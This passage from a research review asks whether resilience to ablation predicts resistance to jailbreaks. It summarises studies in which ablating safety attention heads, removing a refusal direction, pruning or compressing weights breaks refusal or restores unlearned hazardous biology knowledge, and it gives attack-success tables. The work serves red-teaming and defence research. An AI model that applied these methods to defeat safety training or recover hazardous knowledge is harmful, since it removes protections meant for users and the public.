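The rankings agree except for the top two models, but there are only four models, the counts are tiny, and these were plain requests without jailbreaks. On actual jailbreaks, Llama-2 failed on four of the six prompts tested despite its high score. Slightly changing its weights made some of these prompts stop working, which suggests the prompts were closely fitted to the exact weights. Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by optimising a prompt against several changed copies at once.

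*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why a flat region around the weights helps when a model is fine-tuned but may not protect it from adversarial attacks. Fine-tuning tends to keep the weights close to where they started, so they are likely to stay in the flat region. An adversarial attack searches widely for an input on which the model fails, and may find one in another flat region, where the model is confident and wrong.

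### A changed weight and a missing part

The worst-case weight changes in these studies are usually much smaller than an ablation. In a layer of 512 neurons with equally large outgoing weights, zeroing one neuron's weights changes the layer by 1/√512, or 4.4% of its size. That is nearly nine times the upper end of AWP's useful range and about 59 times the largest worst-case change that Stutz and colleagues allowed. A bit flip, however, can change a weight much more than an ablation does, because it can add an enormous value instead of setting the weight to zero.

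Redundancy can also make a network more resilient to ablation without making it more tolerant of small, coordinated weight changes. Splitting a neuron into 1,000 weaker copies, as in the earlier example, protects it against the loss of any one copy. But an attacker who lowers all of the copies' outgoing weights by 10% still removes 10% of the neuron's contribution, the same as without the split.

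The weight studies therefore give only indirect support to the idea that ablation resilience predicts adversarial robustness. Their strongest positive result suggests trying to ablate parts of a network and measure the rise in its adversarial loss instead of its ordinary loss. But that test would require an attack after every removal, which would eliminate the main practical advantage of ablation.

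## Does spreading refusal over more components make jailbreaks harder?

Spreading refusal over more components may make jailbreaks harder. Models trained to spread it over more attention heads or neurons have become much harder to jailbreak, but this also trains them further to refuse, and the main experiment does not separate the two effects. Refusal is the best place to look for a link between ablation resilience and adversarial robustness, because researchers have both removed the parts that support it and attacked it with jailbreaks, sometimes in the same models. But jailbreaks still defeat some models that keep refusing after losing the heads that seem to matter most.

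### Finding the heads that support refusal

To find safety heads, the attention heads that contribute to refusal, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, gave a model a harmful request, ablated one head and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed. The score of head h on request q is

D_KL( p(q) ‖ p(q; h ablated) ),

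where p is the model's probability distribution over next tokens. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The score doesn't check whether the model now complies. Zhou and colleagues assume that a safety-trained model words its refusals in much the same way each time, so a large change is probably a move away from refusing.

The researchers ablated attention heads in two ways. One makes a head spread its attention evenly over the preceding text, so that it can no longer pick out the harmful words but still passes on an average of everything it reads. The other shrinks the head's output almost to zero. Evening out the attention of the highest-scoring head for each request raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered from 4% to 64%. For Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned from the same base model, the share rose from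 27% to 55%. One head holds about 0.006% of the model's weights. None of these requests used a jailbreak.

Zhou and colleagues also looked for heads that matter for harmful requests in general. They compared the last layer's activations on a whole set of requests before and after each ablation, and built up a group by adding whichever head changed the activations most. The table shows how many percentage points the ablations added to Llama-2's rate of harmful answers on one set of requests:

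| Heads chosen for | Form of ablation | 1 head | 3 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests together | Even attention | 63 | 72 | 66 |
| All requests together | Output near zero | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each request separately | Even attention | 66 | 33 | 56 |
| Each request separately | Output near zero | 7 | 32 | 28 |

The rate can fall as more heads go, because a badly damaged model writes nonsense, which does not count as a harmful answer.

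Silencing the heads chosen for all requests barely affected refusal, but evening out their attention broke it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads matter because they extract crucial information from the request. They add that redundancy may hide a head's importance when its output is removed. What Li and Janson call spoofing may also explain part of the difference. A silenced head adds nothing to the residual stream, but a head with even attention adds a value that may have the same effect on later layers as a harmless request. The choice of ablation also changes which heads look important, since the ten highest-scoring heads hardly overlap between the two forms.

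A 2026 preprint, *Critical Safety Attention Heads*, finds that the most damaging form of ablation depends on the model family. It tests two models each from the DeepSeek, Llama and StableLM families, ablating safety heads in three ways: setting their outputs to zero, replacing their outputs with the mean, or evening out their attention. Zeroing the outputs did the most damage in the DeepSeek models, raising the attack success rate by up to 56% while the models still wrote coherently. The Llama models were vulnerable mainly to evened-out attention, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, and the StableLM models were sensitive to several forms of ablation.

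This is a problem for anyone who wants to rank models by how well their refusals survive ablation. Zero ablation would make the Llama models look sturdier than the DeepSeek ones, but spreading attention evenly could reverse the order. If the rankings conflict, at most one can match the models' resistance to jailbreaks, and the ablation results don't indicate which.

### Dropping heads during safety training

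The main evidence that spreading refusal makes jailbreaks harder comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*. They studied Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen and Qwen2 chat models with seven or eight billion weights. Qwen2 has 784 attention heads, and the others have 1,024 each.

Their ranking uses the refusal direction r, which is the average residual stream on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that removing this one direction largely stops chat models from refusing. If o is a head's output at the last token of the request, the head's score is

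|o · r| / ‖r‖.

The score measures how much the head writes along the refusal direction. It uses an absolute value, so a head that writes strongly against refusal scores as high as one that writes strongly for it, and the list may include heads whose removal would make the model refuse more. The top heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues' method found its top heads mainly in early layers.

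Huang and colleagues zeroed the highest-scoring heads for each of 50 harmful requests and used a separate safety model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to judge the answers. Removing a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common. In the paper's examples, after losing between 20 heads (Qwen) and 50 heads (Llama-3), each model answered a request it had previously refused. The test stops at 200 heads, beyond which the answers became too short or incoherent. Even within this range, a harmless answer may not be a refusal. With 200 heads removed, Qwen replied in 46% of cases that it was not sure what the user meant, compared with none at 50 heads.

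They then fine-tuned each model on its own responses to 256 other harmful instructions and to ordinary instructions. Each time the model trained on a harmful instruction, they switched off each head in every layer with 50% probability and doubled the remaining heads' outputs to compensate, so the model had to learn to refuse with a different random half of its heads each time. They left all heads on for the ordinary instructions, which were included to preserve the model's other abilities.

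After this training, harmful answers increased much more gradually as the researchers removed heads. They recalculated the refusal direction for the retrained models, so the test still targeted the heads that scored highest after training.

Resistance to jailbreaks also rose sharply. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after training under four automated jailbreak methods:

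| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen2 | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

The models lost little general ability. Across seven benchmarks and four models, the largest drop was 2.5 percentage points, for Llama-2 on a set of science questions. On MMLU, three models lost about one point and Qwen2 gained 0.1. Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful also changed little, rising from 79% to 81% for Llama-2 and falling slightly for the other three models.

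How readily a model refuses in general may also affect how much protection the training gives it. Before training, Llama-2 refused the most of these harmless requests (79%), followed by Llama-3 (63%), Qwen (54%) and Qwen2 (15%). Averaged over the four jailbreaks, attack success after training rises in the same order, from 0.2% for Llama-2 to 8.4% for Qwen2. The first three models are too close together for their order to mean much, but Qwen2 stands out on both measures.

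### The spread or the extra practice?

Huang and colleagues compared their retrained models only with the originals. To isolate the effect of dropping heads, they would also have needed a third version of each model, fine-tuned on the same instructions for the same ten passes but with no heads dropped. They report that dropout rates of 10% or 30% can cause overfitting and a notable loss of ability, but give no jailbreak results for those rates.

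A short calculation shows why dropping heads should spread refusal, and also why it might do something else. Suppose that refusal beats compliance by a margin of 8, and that two heads contribute 4 each. With a dropout rate of one half, both heads are off in a quarter of the training steps and the margin vanishes. If 16 heads contribute 0.5 each, all of them are off only once in 65,536 steps. More generally, if head i contributes cᵢ, dropout at this rate gives the margin a variance of

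c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²,

which is 32 for the two heads and 4 for the sixteen. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026), which applies the idea to neurons, makes a similar argument: for the same total margin, the training penalty is smaller when more neurons contribute.

But training doesn't hold the total margin fixed. A model can also lower its loss by raising the margin from 8 to 20, so that it still refuses when many heads are off. An attack that lowers the margin by 10 would then fail whether two heads or sixteen produced that margin. To test whether spreading refusal over more heads helps, researchers would need to compare models that have equal margins on ordinary harmful requests but differ in how many heads contribute.

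Other results suggest that a model can gain resistance without deliberately spreading refusal over more components. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) includes a baseline called "RT", apparently ordinary refusal training, which cut the average success rate of six jailbreaks on Llama-2 from 14.2% to 2.2%. It also cut the model's compliance with harmless requests that sound harmful from 72% to 30%. *How to Make LLMs Safer?* amplifies the heads that detect harm and the heads that produce refusals, which is nearly the opposite of spreading. Under one jailbreak method, this raised the share of Llama-3's answers that a judge considered safe from 77% to 99%.

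Training without dropout can also make refusal more resilient to ablation. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) reports fine-tuning models on longer refusals. Removing the refusal direction normally lowered refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points, but the fine-tuned models still refused over 90% of the time. The researchers believe that longer refusals spread the safety signal over more dimensions. If they are right, refusal might also become more spread out in the control for Huang and colleagues' experiment, so anyone running that control should repeat the head-removal test as well as the jailbreaks.

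The best sign that removing parts during training helps a model resist attacks is a test that varied how often they were removed. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes a method that removes the refusal direction from Llama-3 at random during safety training. The model was undertrained against attacks when the direction was removed too rarely, and it refused too many harmless requests when the direction was removed too often. More frequent removal may therefore work partly by making the model more inclined to refuse anything. Training on answers that begin harmfully also mattered, since resistance to one jailbreak method fell without it.

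In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) spread refusal over more neurons and test the model against both jailbreaks and the removal of safety neurons. At intervals during fine-tuning, they fit a simple classifier in each layer to find the neurons that best distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They zero these neurons and train the model to refuse without them. Other neurons then take over, and the next round finds and zeroes those. Across three models and six attacks, they report attack success rates near zero. But the training also rewards refusal with all neurons in place, so practice at refusing could again explain part of the gain. Their mathematical guarantee covers only attacks that remove neurons.

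*Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026) uses a fairer design. It examines a training method meant to redistribute the information behind refusal, and what that method adds beyond fine-tuning or distillation alone. It also removes refusal directions one after another, since a new direction may appear once the first is gone. The study concerns ablation, so the design would need to include jailbreaks to settle whether spreading refusal makes them harder.

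Comparing success rates across papers will not replace such a control, because the attacks, requests and judges differ. On the original Llama-2, Huang and colleagues' jailbreaks succeeded between 38% and 100% of the time, while Coalson and Hong's succeeded 14.2% of the time on average.

### Many heads, one direction

Refusal can depend on many heads and still have a single weak point if those heads all write along the same refusal direction. If some of the heads are ablated, the others can compensate, but removing the direction from the residual stream removes what every head and MLP layer has written along it.

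Coalson and Hong found that removing one direction was enough to make attack success rise sharply in four current models. Other researchers had found that refusal involves several features, but the remaining features did not work as backups. All six jailbreaks that Coalson and Hong tested also reduced activity along the same direction, by up to 83%.

Their remedy is to teach the model several refusal directions, each able to trigger refusal by itself. They find one direction, remove it and train the model to refuse without it. Then they find the new direction, remove both and train again. Across five models, this cut the average success rate of the six jailbreaks to 1.6%, a reduction of 90–97% from the original models. The resulting models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests on average. This is better evidence that independent backups help than a count of heads is, although here too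 the models received extra refusal training along with the new structure.

### Removing a head and misdirecting it

Two other studies found that a model can keep refusing after attention heads are removed and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) reports that removing the top-ranked safety heads changed at most one of 39 to 50 refusals in each of three models, but inputs aimed at the same layers often jailbroke two of them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found no single head whose removal reduced refusal in a model with 1.5 billion weights, but the model could still be jailbroken.

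Self-repair may be one reason why removing heads changes so little. Another is that removing a head only eliminates its contribution to refusal, whereas an input that misdirects the head can make it work against refusal. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to a refusal score, and the model refuses when the score is above 6. Removing three heads lowers the score to 7, so the model still refuses. If an input instead makes those three heads contribute −1 each, the score falls to 4 and the model complies.

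Spreading refusal would help against an attack that can misdirect only a few heads. If 100 heads each add 0.1, making three of them subtract 0.1 instead lowers the total from 10 to 9.4. But every head's output depends on the input, directly or through earlier layers, so an attacker may be able to shift all of them slightly. Lowering each contribution by 0.05 reduces the total to 5, and the model complies. The earlier linear model with a thousand weak features has the same weakness.

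Whether spreading refusal helps therefore depends on how many heads a jailbreak can affect. Huang and colleagues compared the eight highest-scoring heads in Llama-2 on plain harmful requests and on jailbreaks. The heads' combined score was lower under every jailbreak, although different methods weakened different heads and one method raised the score of one head. This fits the idea that jailbreaks work through a few heads, but those were the heads that mattered before any training to spread refusal. An attacker might find inputs that affect more heads in a model whose refusal is more widely spread.

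### Heads that keep signalling harm

Some attention heads that respond to harmful requests stay active during a successful jailbreak. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, an ICML oral presentation, Yin, Han and Li (2026) paired plain requests that a model refused with jailbroken versions that it answered. They obtained 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3 from about 10,000 attack samples. They measured each head's signed contribution to refusal on ordinary requests, plain harmful requests and successful jailbreaks.

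They looked for heads that clearly distinguished harmful from harmless requests and grouped them by their response to the jailbreaks. These are the results for the early and middle layers they analysed:

| Response to a successful jailbreak | Llama-3 (416 heads) | Llama-2 (480 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to refusal falls | 21 | 20 |
| Contribution to refusal rises | 17 | 19 |
| Little change | 80 | 43 |

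Most of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers, and the strengthened ones were mainly in layers 5 to 12. Both groups responded similarly to the words of the harmful request, but the text the jailbreak added around the request pushed them in opposite directions.

Yin and colleagues tested whether the suppressed heads matter by shifting those heads' outputs against refusal while the model read plain harmful requests. Shifting eight heads raised the rate of harmful answers from about 0% to 95% in Llama-3 and 82% in Llama-2, while shifting about 20 random heads produced rates of only 4% and 10%. The test changed the heads' outputs but did not remove the heads, so it does not show whether refusal would survive without them. It shows one way to defeat refusal, and Yin and colleagues do not claim that real jailbreaks work only this way.

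The strengthened heads do help maintain the internal signal of harm. Suppressing them during jailbreaks reduced average activity in the middle layers by 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. But the models had complied even with these heads fully active, so redundancy in recognising harm doesn't guarantee that refusal is redundant too.

It may be more useful for detecting harmful requests. Yin and colleagues built a detector that reads the activations that differ most between harmful and harmless requests, including many outside the strengthened group. It needs no further training of the model and only one pass through it. They scored it by macro-F1, which balances missed harmful requests against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Averaged over ten datasets, the detector scored 0.888 with Llama-3, slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, a model trained specifically for this task.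 Counting Llama-3's own refusals as detections gave 0.797. The gain was larger with Gemma-2B, from 0.470 to 0.853, but with Llama-2 the detector reached only 0.752.

A developer with access to the model's activations can therefore sometimes catch a jailbreak that the model fails to refuse. But as with the graph-based detector for images, the attacks in these datasets were not designed to evade the detector.

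### Which kind of prediction each result supports

Huang and colleagues' training made all four models both more resilient to ablation and more robust to attack, as we would expect if resilience causes robustness. Gao and colleagues also improved both properties, and Coalson and Hong's training under ablation reduced jailbreak success in five models. But without a control that separates the effect of spreading refusal over more components from the other effects of training, these results support only the claim that one kind of training can improve both properties, not that one improvement causes the other.

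Most of the evidence is against using resilience under ablation to rank models by jailbreak resistance. A head-removal test cannot separate easily jailbroken models from resistant ones if nearly all refusals survive it in both. The six-model comparison also suggests that the ranking could change with the form of ablation.

Yin and colleagues found that, within a single model, a small set of heads can help explain how jailbreaks succeed. They did not show whether the requests the model stops refusing after the fewest ablations are also the easiest to jailbreak. Huang and colleagues' method could test this directly, because it ranks and removes heads separately for each request. Researchers could compare the number of heads they must remove to stop the model refusing a request with the number of attack steps needed to jailbreak the same request.

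## Can damage tests forecast attack success across many language models?

Damage tests can forecast attack success to some extent, at least among models trained to lose hazardous knowledge. Researchers deleted 15% of the weights in each of 65 versions of one such model. The versions that regained the most knowledge were generally also the most vulnerable to adversarial prompts, with a correlation of 0.87. But nearly all of these versions are snapshots from eight training runs, so they provide far fewer than 65 independent cases. A similar comparison of nine models found no clear correlation for jailbreaks. The deletion test also measured whether a safeguard survives damage, not whether general ability does.

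### Sixty-five models with suppressed knowledge

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping its other abilities. A developer might use it to stop a chatbot from helping someone make a biological weapon. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Before unlearning, the model answered 70% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

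For each method, they saved eight checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) at even intervals during training. They also included a model that other researchers had already published, for a total of 65 models. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised a model's WMDP-Bio score.

Some of these models say little about resistance to attack. Early checkpoints have barely begun to unlearn, and some later ones can hardly write. Che and colleagues therefore gave each model a weight in their statistics, its unlearning score:

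(drop in hazardous knowledge − drop in general ability) / (drop that would bring hazardous knowledge down to guessing).

For the best model, hazardous knowledge fell by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, and a fall to guessing would have been 0.45, so the score is 0.43/0.45 = 0.96. The table shows the best checkpoint for each method, with its WMDP-Bio score before and after the most successful attack of each kind:

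| Unlearning method | Unlearning score | Before attack | Best attack on the input | Best change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
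| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

### Eleven attacks

Five of the attacks changed only the input. One was a hand-written prompt that presented the questions as part of a verified answer key, and the other four searched automatically for text to add. The same added text had to work for every question, so that a rise in the score would reflect recovered knowledge rather than a trick that forces a particular answer.

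The other six attacks changed the model. Two shifted its internal vectors, either the token vectors or the activations at layer 5. Three fine-tuned it briefly, one on harmless encyclopedia text and two on biology papers. The sixth, pruning, is the most similar to ablation. It scores each weight by its size and the size of the inputs it receives, then sets the lowest-scoring 15% to zero.

This is a mild form of damage because it removes the least important weights first, and the earlier pruning studies found that image classifiers can lose many more of their weakest connections than this with little effect on accuracy. It also removes individual weights, whereas most ablation studies of language models remove whole neurons, heads or layers.

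### Pruning ranks the models and fine-tuning sets a bound

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the paper, lists how well each change to the model predicted the success of the best input attack. It also compares the strength of each change with that of the input attacks:

| Change to the model | Correlation with best input attack | Share of input attacks it beat | Strength relative to input attacks |
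|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 0.87 | 20% | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | 0.84 | 51% | 1.72 |
| Shifting activations | 0.66 | 72% | 2.94 |
| Shifting token vectors | 0.58 | 54% | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning on biology (better of two) | −0.16 | 98% | 8.12 |

Pruning, the weakest attack, is the best predictor. It brings back little knowledge, so it would badly underestimate what an attacker can recover, but it ranks the models in roughly the right order. Fine-tuning on biology gives a cautious upper estimate, since the better of its two versions matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. However, it gives almost no information about which models are easier to attack with prompts.

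This may be because fine-tuning on biology is too strong to separate the models. In seven of the eight rows of the first table, the best change to the model restored the score to 57–71%, whether prompts had recovered one point or fourteen.

Pruning also took little compute, at 224 passes through the model. One of the automated prompt searches took 5,120 to 25,600 passes, plus some backward passes, which take more compute. This saving matters less than it seems because the hand-written prompt required no search, and the success rates of the five input attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97. Pruning therefore predicts the best prompt attack about as well as one prompt attack predicts another.

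### Do all the attacks exploit the same weakness?

Che and colleagues also asked how many separate kinds of vulnerability underlie the eleven attacks. They used principal component analysis, which finds a few scores per model that reproduce as much of the variation in the results as possible. Three components explained 89% of the variation. If the attacks were unrelated and varied equally, three components would explain only about 27% (3/11). The researchers conclude that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

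The 89% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they centred the results without putting the attacks on a common scale, so attacks with large effects dominate the total variance. Suppose the gains from the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology had five times the standard deviation of the gains from the other nine attacks, and that all eleven were unrelated. The total variance would be 2 × 25 + 9 = 59, and the three largest components would account for 51 of that, or 86%. In the real data, the first component separates these two attacks from the other nine.

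Correlations don't depend on scale, so they are better evidence of a shared weakness. The input attacks correlate strongly with one another. When the researchers grouped attacks by their correlations, pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text were in the same group as the input attacks that do not use gradients. The two kinds of fine-tuning on biology differed from the other attacks and from each other.

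### What survives, and what fails

In this test, a resilient model is one that still answers incorrectly after pruning, because the researchers want its hazardous knowledge to stay suppressed. A high score is therefore a bad result, unlike in an ordinary ablation test, where a resilient model still answers correctly. A model whose score rises after pruning has lost part of its safeguard but must have kept enough general ability to read the questions and pick the right options.

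The correlation of 0.87 therefore does not show that models which keep their general ability under ablation are harder to attack. The paper measured general ability before any attack, so it cannot show whether general resilience would have predicted attack success. In a close parallel, Stutz and colleagues found that the damage from changing image classifiers' weights predicted adversarial robustness when they measured that damage on adversarial images. Peng and colleagues also found that refusal and exam performance respond differently to changed weights.

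The attacks may also add new knowledge instead of recovering old knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many tests of unlearning put information into the model, so a higher score need not mean that the knowledge was there all along. This objection could apply to fine-tuning on biology papers. However, a single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, which is hard to explain as new learning. Pruning is even less likely to teach a model biology, because it only sets weights to zero. But the researchers used 64 held-out WMDP-Bio questions to prepare every attack except fine-tuning, so pruning may have spared the weights that matter most for such questions.

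Another objection in the same critique is that multiple-choice scores can reflect quirks of the test. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) finds that the answer format of unlearned models generally does not conceal knowledge, but that the performance of RMU-trained models depends markedly on the format.

Other work confirms that compression can undo unlearning. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that storing an unlearned model's weights in four bits each restores much of the lost knowledge. A LessWrong post, *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, repeats the finding with a different benchmark and model family and extends the test to pruning. Developers routinely compress models before release, so a model that passes its tests at full precision may regain the knowledge in the version that people use. These experiments do not compare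 the effect of compression damage with that of prompts.

### An attack the developers had not seen

A predictor is most useful for attacks nobody has tried yet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, contributed an attack that only its affiliates on the team knew about. The correlations were weaker than before, but pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text still predicted the attack's success. Fine-tuning on biology matched or beat the attack on 60 of the 65 models.

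Prediction was harder when the questions changed as well. Scores on WMDP-Bio correlated at 0.64 with scores on the institute's own biology test, so Che and colleagues tried to predict the part of the institute's scores that WMDP-Bio did not explain. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text were again the best predictors, and the other correlations were weak. The researchers conclude that changes to a model can help predict its response to new attacks, but not necessarily its behaviour on new tasks.

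These tests can improve some predictions for someone who has already tried several prompt attacks. Including changes to the model raised the correlation between the predicted and actual worst case from 0.77 to 0.83 when four attacks were used as predictors. It did not consistently improve predictions of the average input attack.

Pruning may contribute little to that improvement. The paper lists the five best of 220 possible three-attack combinations, and none includes pruning, although each includes some other change to the model. Because pruning behaves so much like certain prompt attacks, it is useful mainly as a substitute for them and may add little information when an evaluator has already run them.

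### How many independent cases?

Eight checkpoints from one training run are not independent, and the last few may differ only slightly. The methods also overlap, since two of the eight are versions of RMU. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the points are not independent and do not treat their p-values as formal tests.

A correlation of 0.87 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.92 with 65 independent models, but about 0.43 to 0.98 with only eight, one per method. With eight, pruning would still predict better than chance, but the correlation of 0.66 for shifted activations would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

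Another problem is that, at the best checkpoints in the first table, prompts recovered no more than two points for five of the eight methods. Much of the variation that pruning predicts may therefore be the gap between those five and the other three, ELM and the two versions of RMU. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, which covers three model families, only partly supports this grouping. It also found ELM vulnerable, with accuracy of up to 57.3% after irrelevant Hindi text was added, but it found RMU robust.

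The regression analysis partly addresses the concern about independence. The researchers fitted each predictor on seven methods and tested it on the eighth, so it could not succeed merely by matching neighbouring checkpoints. But every listed combination includes at least one input attack, so the analysis does not test whether damage alone can forecast the results for a new method. These data also cannot show whether the relation holds for a different base model, however they are split.

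### From lost knowledge to refusals

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with jailbreaks on nine fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model. Fine-tuning on examples of compliance beat the best input attack on eight of them. The exception was a model already trained to comply with everything, which had no safeguard to remove. They found no clear correlation between how well changes to the model worked and how well the best input attack worked. With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to pass the usual significance test, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The success of changes to the model did correlate well with the success of a different attack, a private method from the company Haize Labs that jailbreaks a model over several turns of conversation.

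In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk on these results, Casper (2025) suggests using pruning as a proxy for a model's vulnerability to prompts the evaluator doesn't know about. The data support this for unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B. The relation might be weaker for refusals, since Srivastava and Panda found that a model can keep refusing without its top safety heads and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Pruning spreads damage over the whole network, so it might detect a weakness that removing a few heads misses, but nine models are too few to tell.

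## Which measures predict adversarial robustness better, and how should a new one be tested?

Several other measures have more evidence than ablation resilience, but none reliably predicts adversarial robustness across architectures and training methods. Those that track robust accuracy most closely usually require running an attack, which removes much of the reason for using them. A fair test of ablation resilience would need about 85 independently trained models to detect a modest correlation. It would also have to check whether resilience improves predictions already based on model size, ordinary accuracy and a quick attack.

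### Distance to the decision boundary

The most direct rival is the input margin, the shortest distance from an input to a point where the model changes its answer. This is close to the definition of adversarial robustness, since an attack can succeed only if its limit exceeds the margin. Nobody can calculate the margin exactly for a large network, so Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, use an approximation that treats the network as linear near the input:

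margin ≈ (score of correct class − score of rival class) / ‖difference between the two scores' gradients‖.

If the correct class's score leads by 4 and the difference between the gradients has length 2, the margin is about 4/2 = 2. The estimate is less accurate when the network is less linear. Repeating the calculation in small steps improves it, but DeepFool, the standard procedure for this, is itself an adversarial attack.

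The size of the gradient alone is easier to measure, but it leaves out the other half of the formula, the correct class's lead. Doubling all of a network's scores doubles both, so the network looks twice as sensitive even though an attacker needs exactly the same shift.

Mouton and colleagues used margins to predict accuracy on new, unaltered images. Ordinary input margins failed on most of their tasks, but margins did much better when measured only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. An attacker can move an image in any direction, so a measure that predicts ordinary accuracy well may leave out the directions that matter most for robustness.

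### Sensitivity of the output

Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, compares a neural network to a chaotic system, in which small differences grow over time. If h is the network's output and δ an adversarial change to the input x, the susceptibility ratio is

ψ = |h(x + δ) − h(x)| / |δ|,

averaged over many inputs and attack sizes. Kent trained five ResNets and 24 plain convolutional networks, with 2 to 64 layers, to recognise 101 kinds of food. At one attack size, the ratio correlated at −0.911 with accuracy under attack.

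This is the strongest correlation of any rival measure, but it comes close to using an attack to predict itself, because δ comes from a five-step search for the change that moves the output most. Depth may also explain much of the correlation. In the plain networks, the average ratio rose from about 590 with two layers to about 3,100 with 32. The ResNets' ratios were all between 781 and 893, and among them Kent found only a minor correspondence between the ratio and accuracy. None of the networks had adversarial training. The ratio also depends on the scale of the output scores, so multiplying them all by ten makes a network look ten times as susceptible without changing any of its answers.

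Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, measure robustness without running an attack. They use the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how quickly the model's output probabilities change as the input moves. For a small shift δ, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities is about ½ δᵀFδ, so the largest eigenvalue measures the model's sensitivity in the direction where the probabilities change most.

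On CIFAR-10, one version of this measure ranked four architectures in the same order as their vulnerability to the Carlini-Wagner attack, while another version swapped two of them. This is weak evidence, because a random ranking of four models would be correct one time in 24. For a ResNet18, calculating the measure took about three times as long as running PGD on the same number of images. Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to diagnose why a model is vulnerable, and say that it does not replace attacks.

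### Effective dimensionality

Of all these rivals, effective dimensionality is the most like ablation resilience, because it depends on how a model responds to changes in its weights. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, define it as

N = λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + λ₂/(λ₂ + z) + …,

where each λ is the curvature of the loss along one direction in the space of weights, and z is a constant. A direction with strong curvature adds nearly 1 to the total, and a flat one adds nearly 0. With z = 1 and curvatures of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01, the total is 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.01 = 2.41. A low value means that the weights can move in most directions with little effect on the loss.

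Khachaturov and Mullins compared dimensionality with adversarial robustness in several families of image classifiers, including ResNet, VGG and YOLO models. They divided each model's accuracy under attack by its ordinary accuracy, so that a more accurate model would not automatically look more robust. Models with lower dimensionality usually kept more of their accuracy under attack, but ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on the CIFAR datasets did not follow this trend. The number of parameters was a poor predictor of robustness across families, although larger models tended to be more robust within a family.

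The relation was stronger in a comparison of training methods within three architectures. Effective dimensionality explained at least 73% of the variation in robustness, a correlation of about −0.85 or stronger. However, this comparison excluded outliers, mainly poorly trained models. Adversarial training also lowers dimensionality and raises robustness, so much of the correlation may only reflect whether a network had such training. Effective dimensionality can also depend on how the weights are scaled, as can the standard measure of sharpness that Stutz and colleagues criticised.

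### Geometry of internal representations

*Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* tests robustness on newly collected or blurred photographs, not adversarial inputs. Its method builds a graph by linking images of the same class whose internal representations are close together, then measures the graph's shape. Across checkpoints of a ResNet-18, accuracy on such photographs had a rank correlation of −0.88 with a measure of the graph's overall complexity and 0.68 with its average curvature.

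A much simpler measure, the length of the representation vectors, did slightly better, with a correlation of −0.91. A measure of how unevenly the vectors spread over different directions reached 0.93. High correlations across checkpoints are easy to get, because anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with steadily rising accuracy. The paper recommends its combined score only for comparing checkpoints within one training run.

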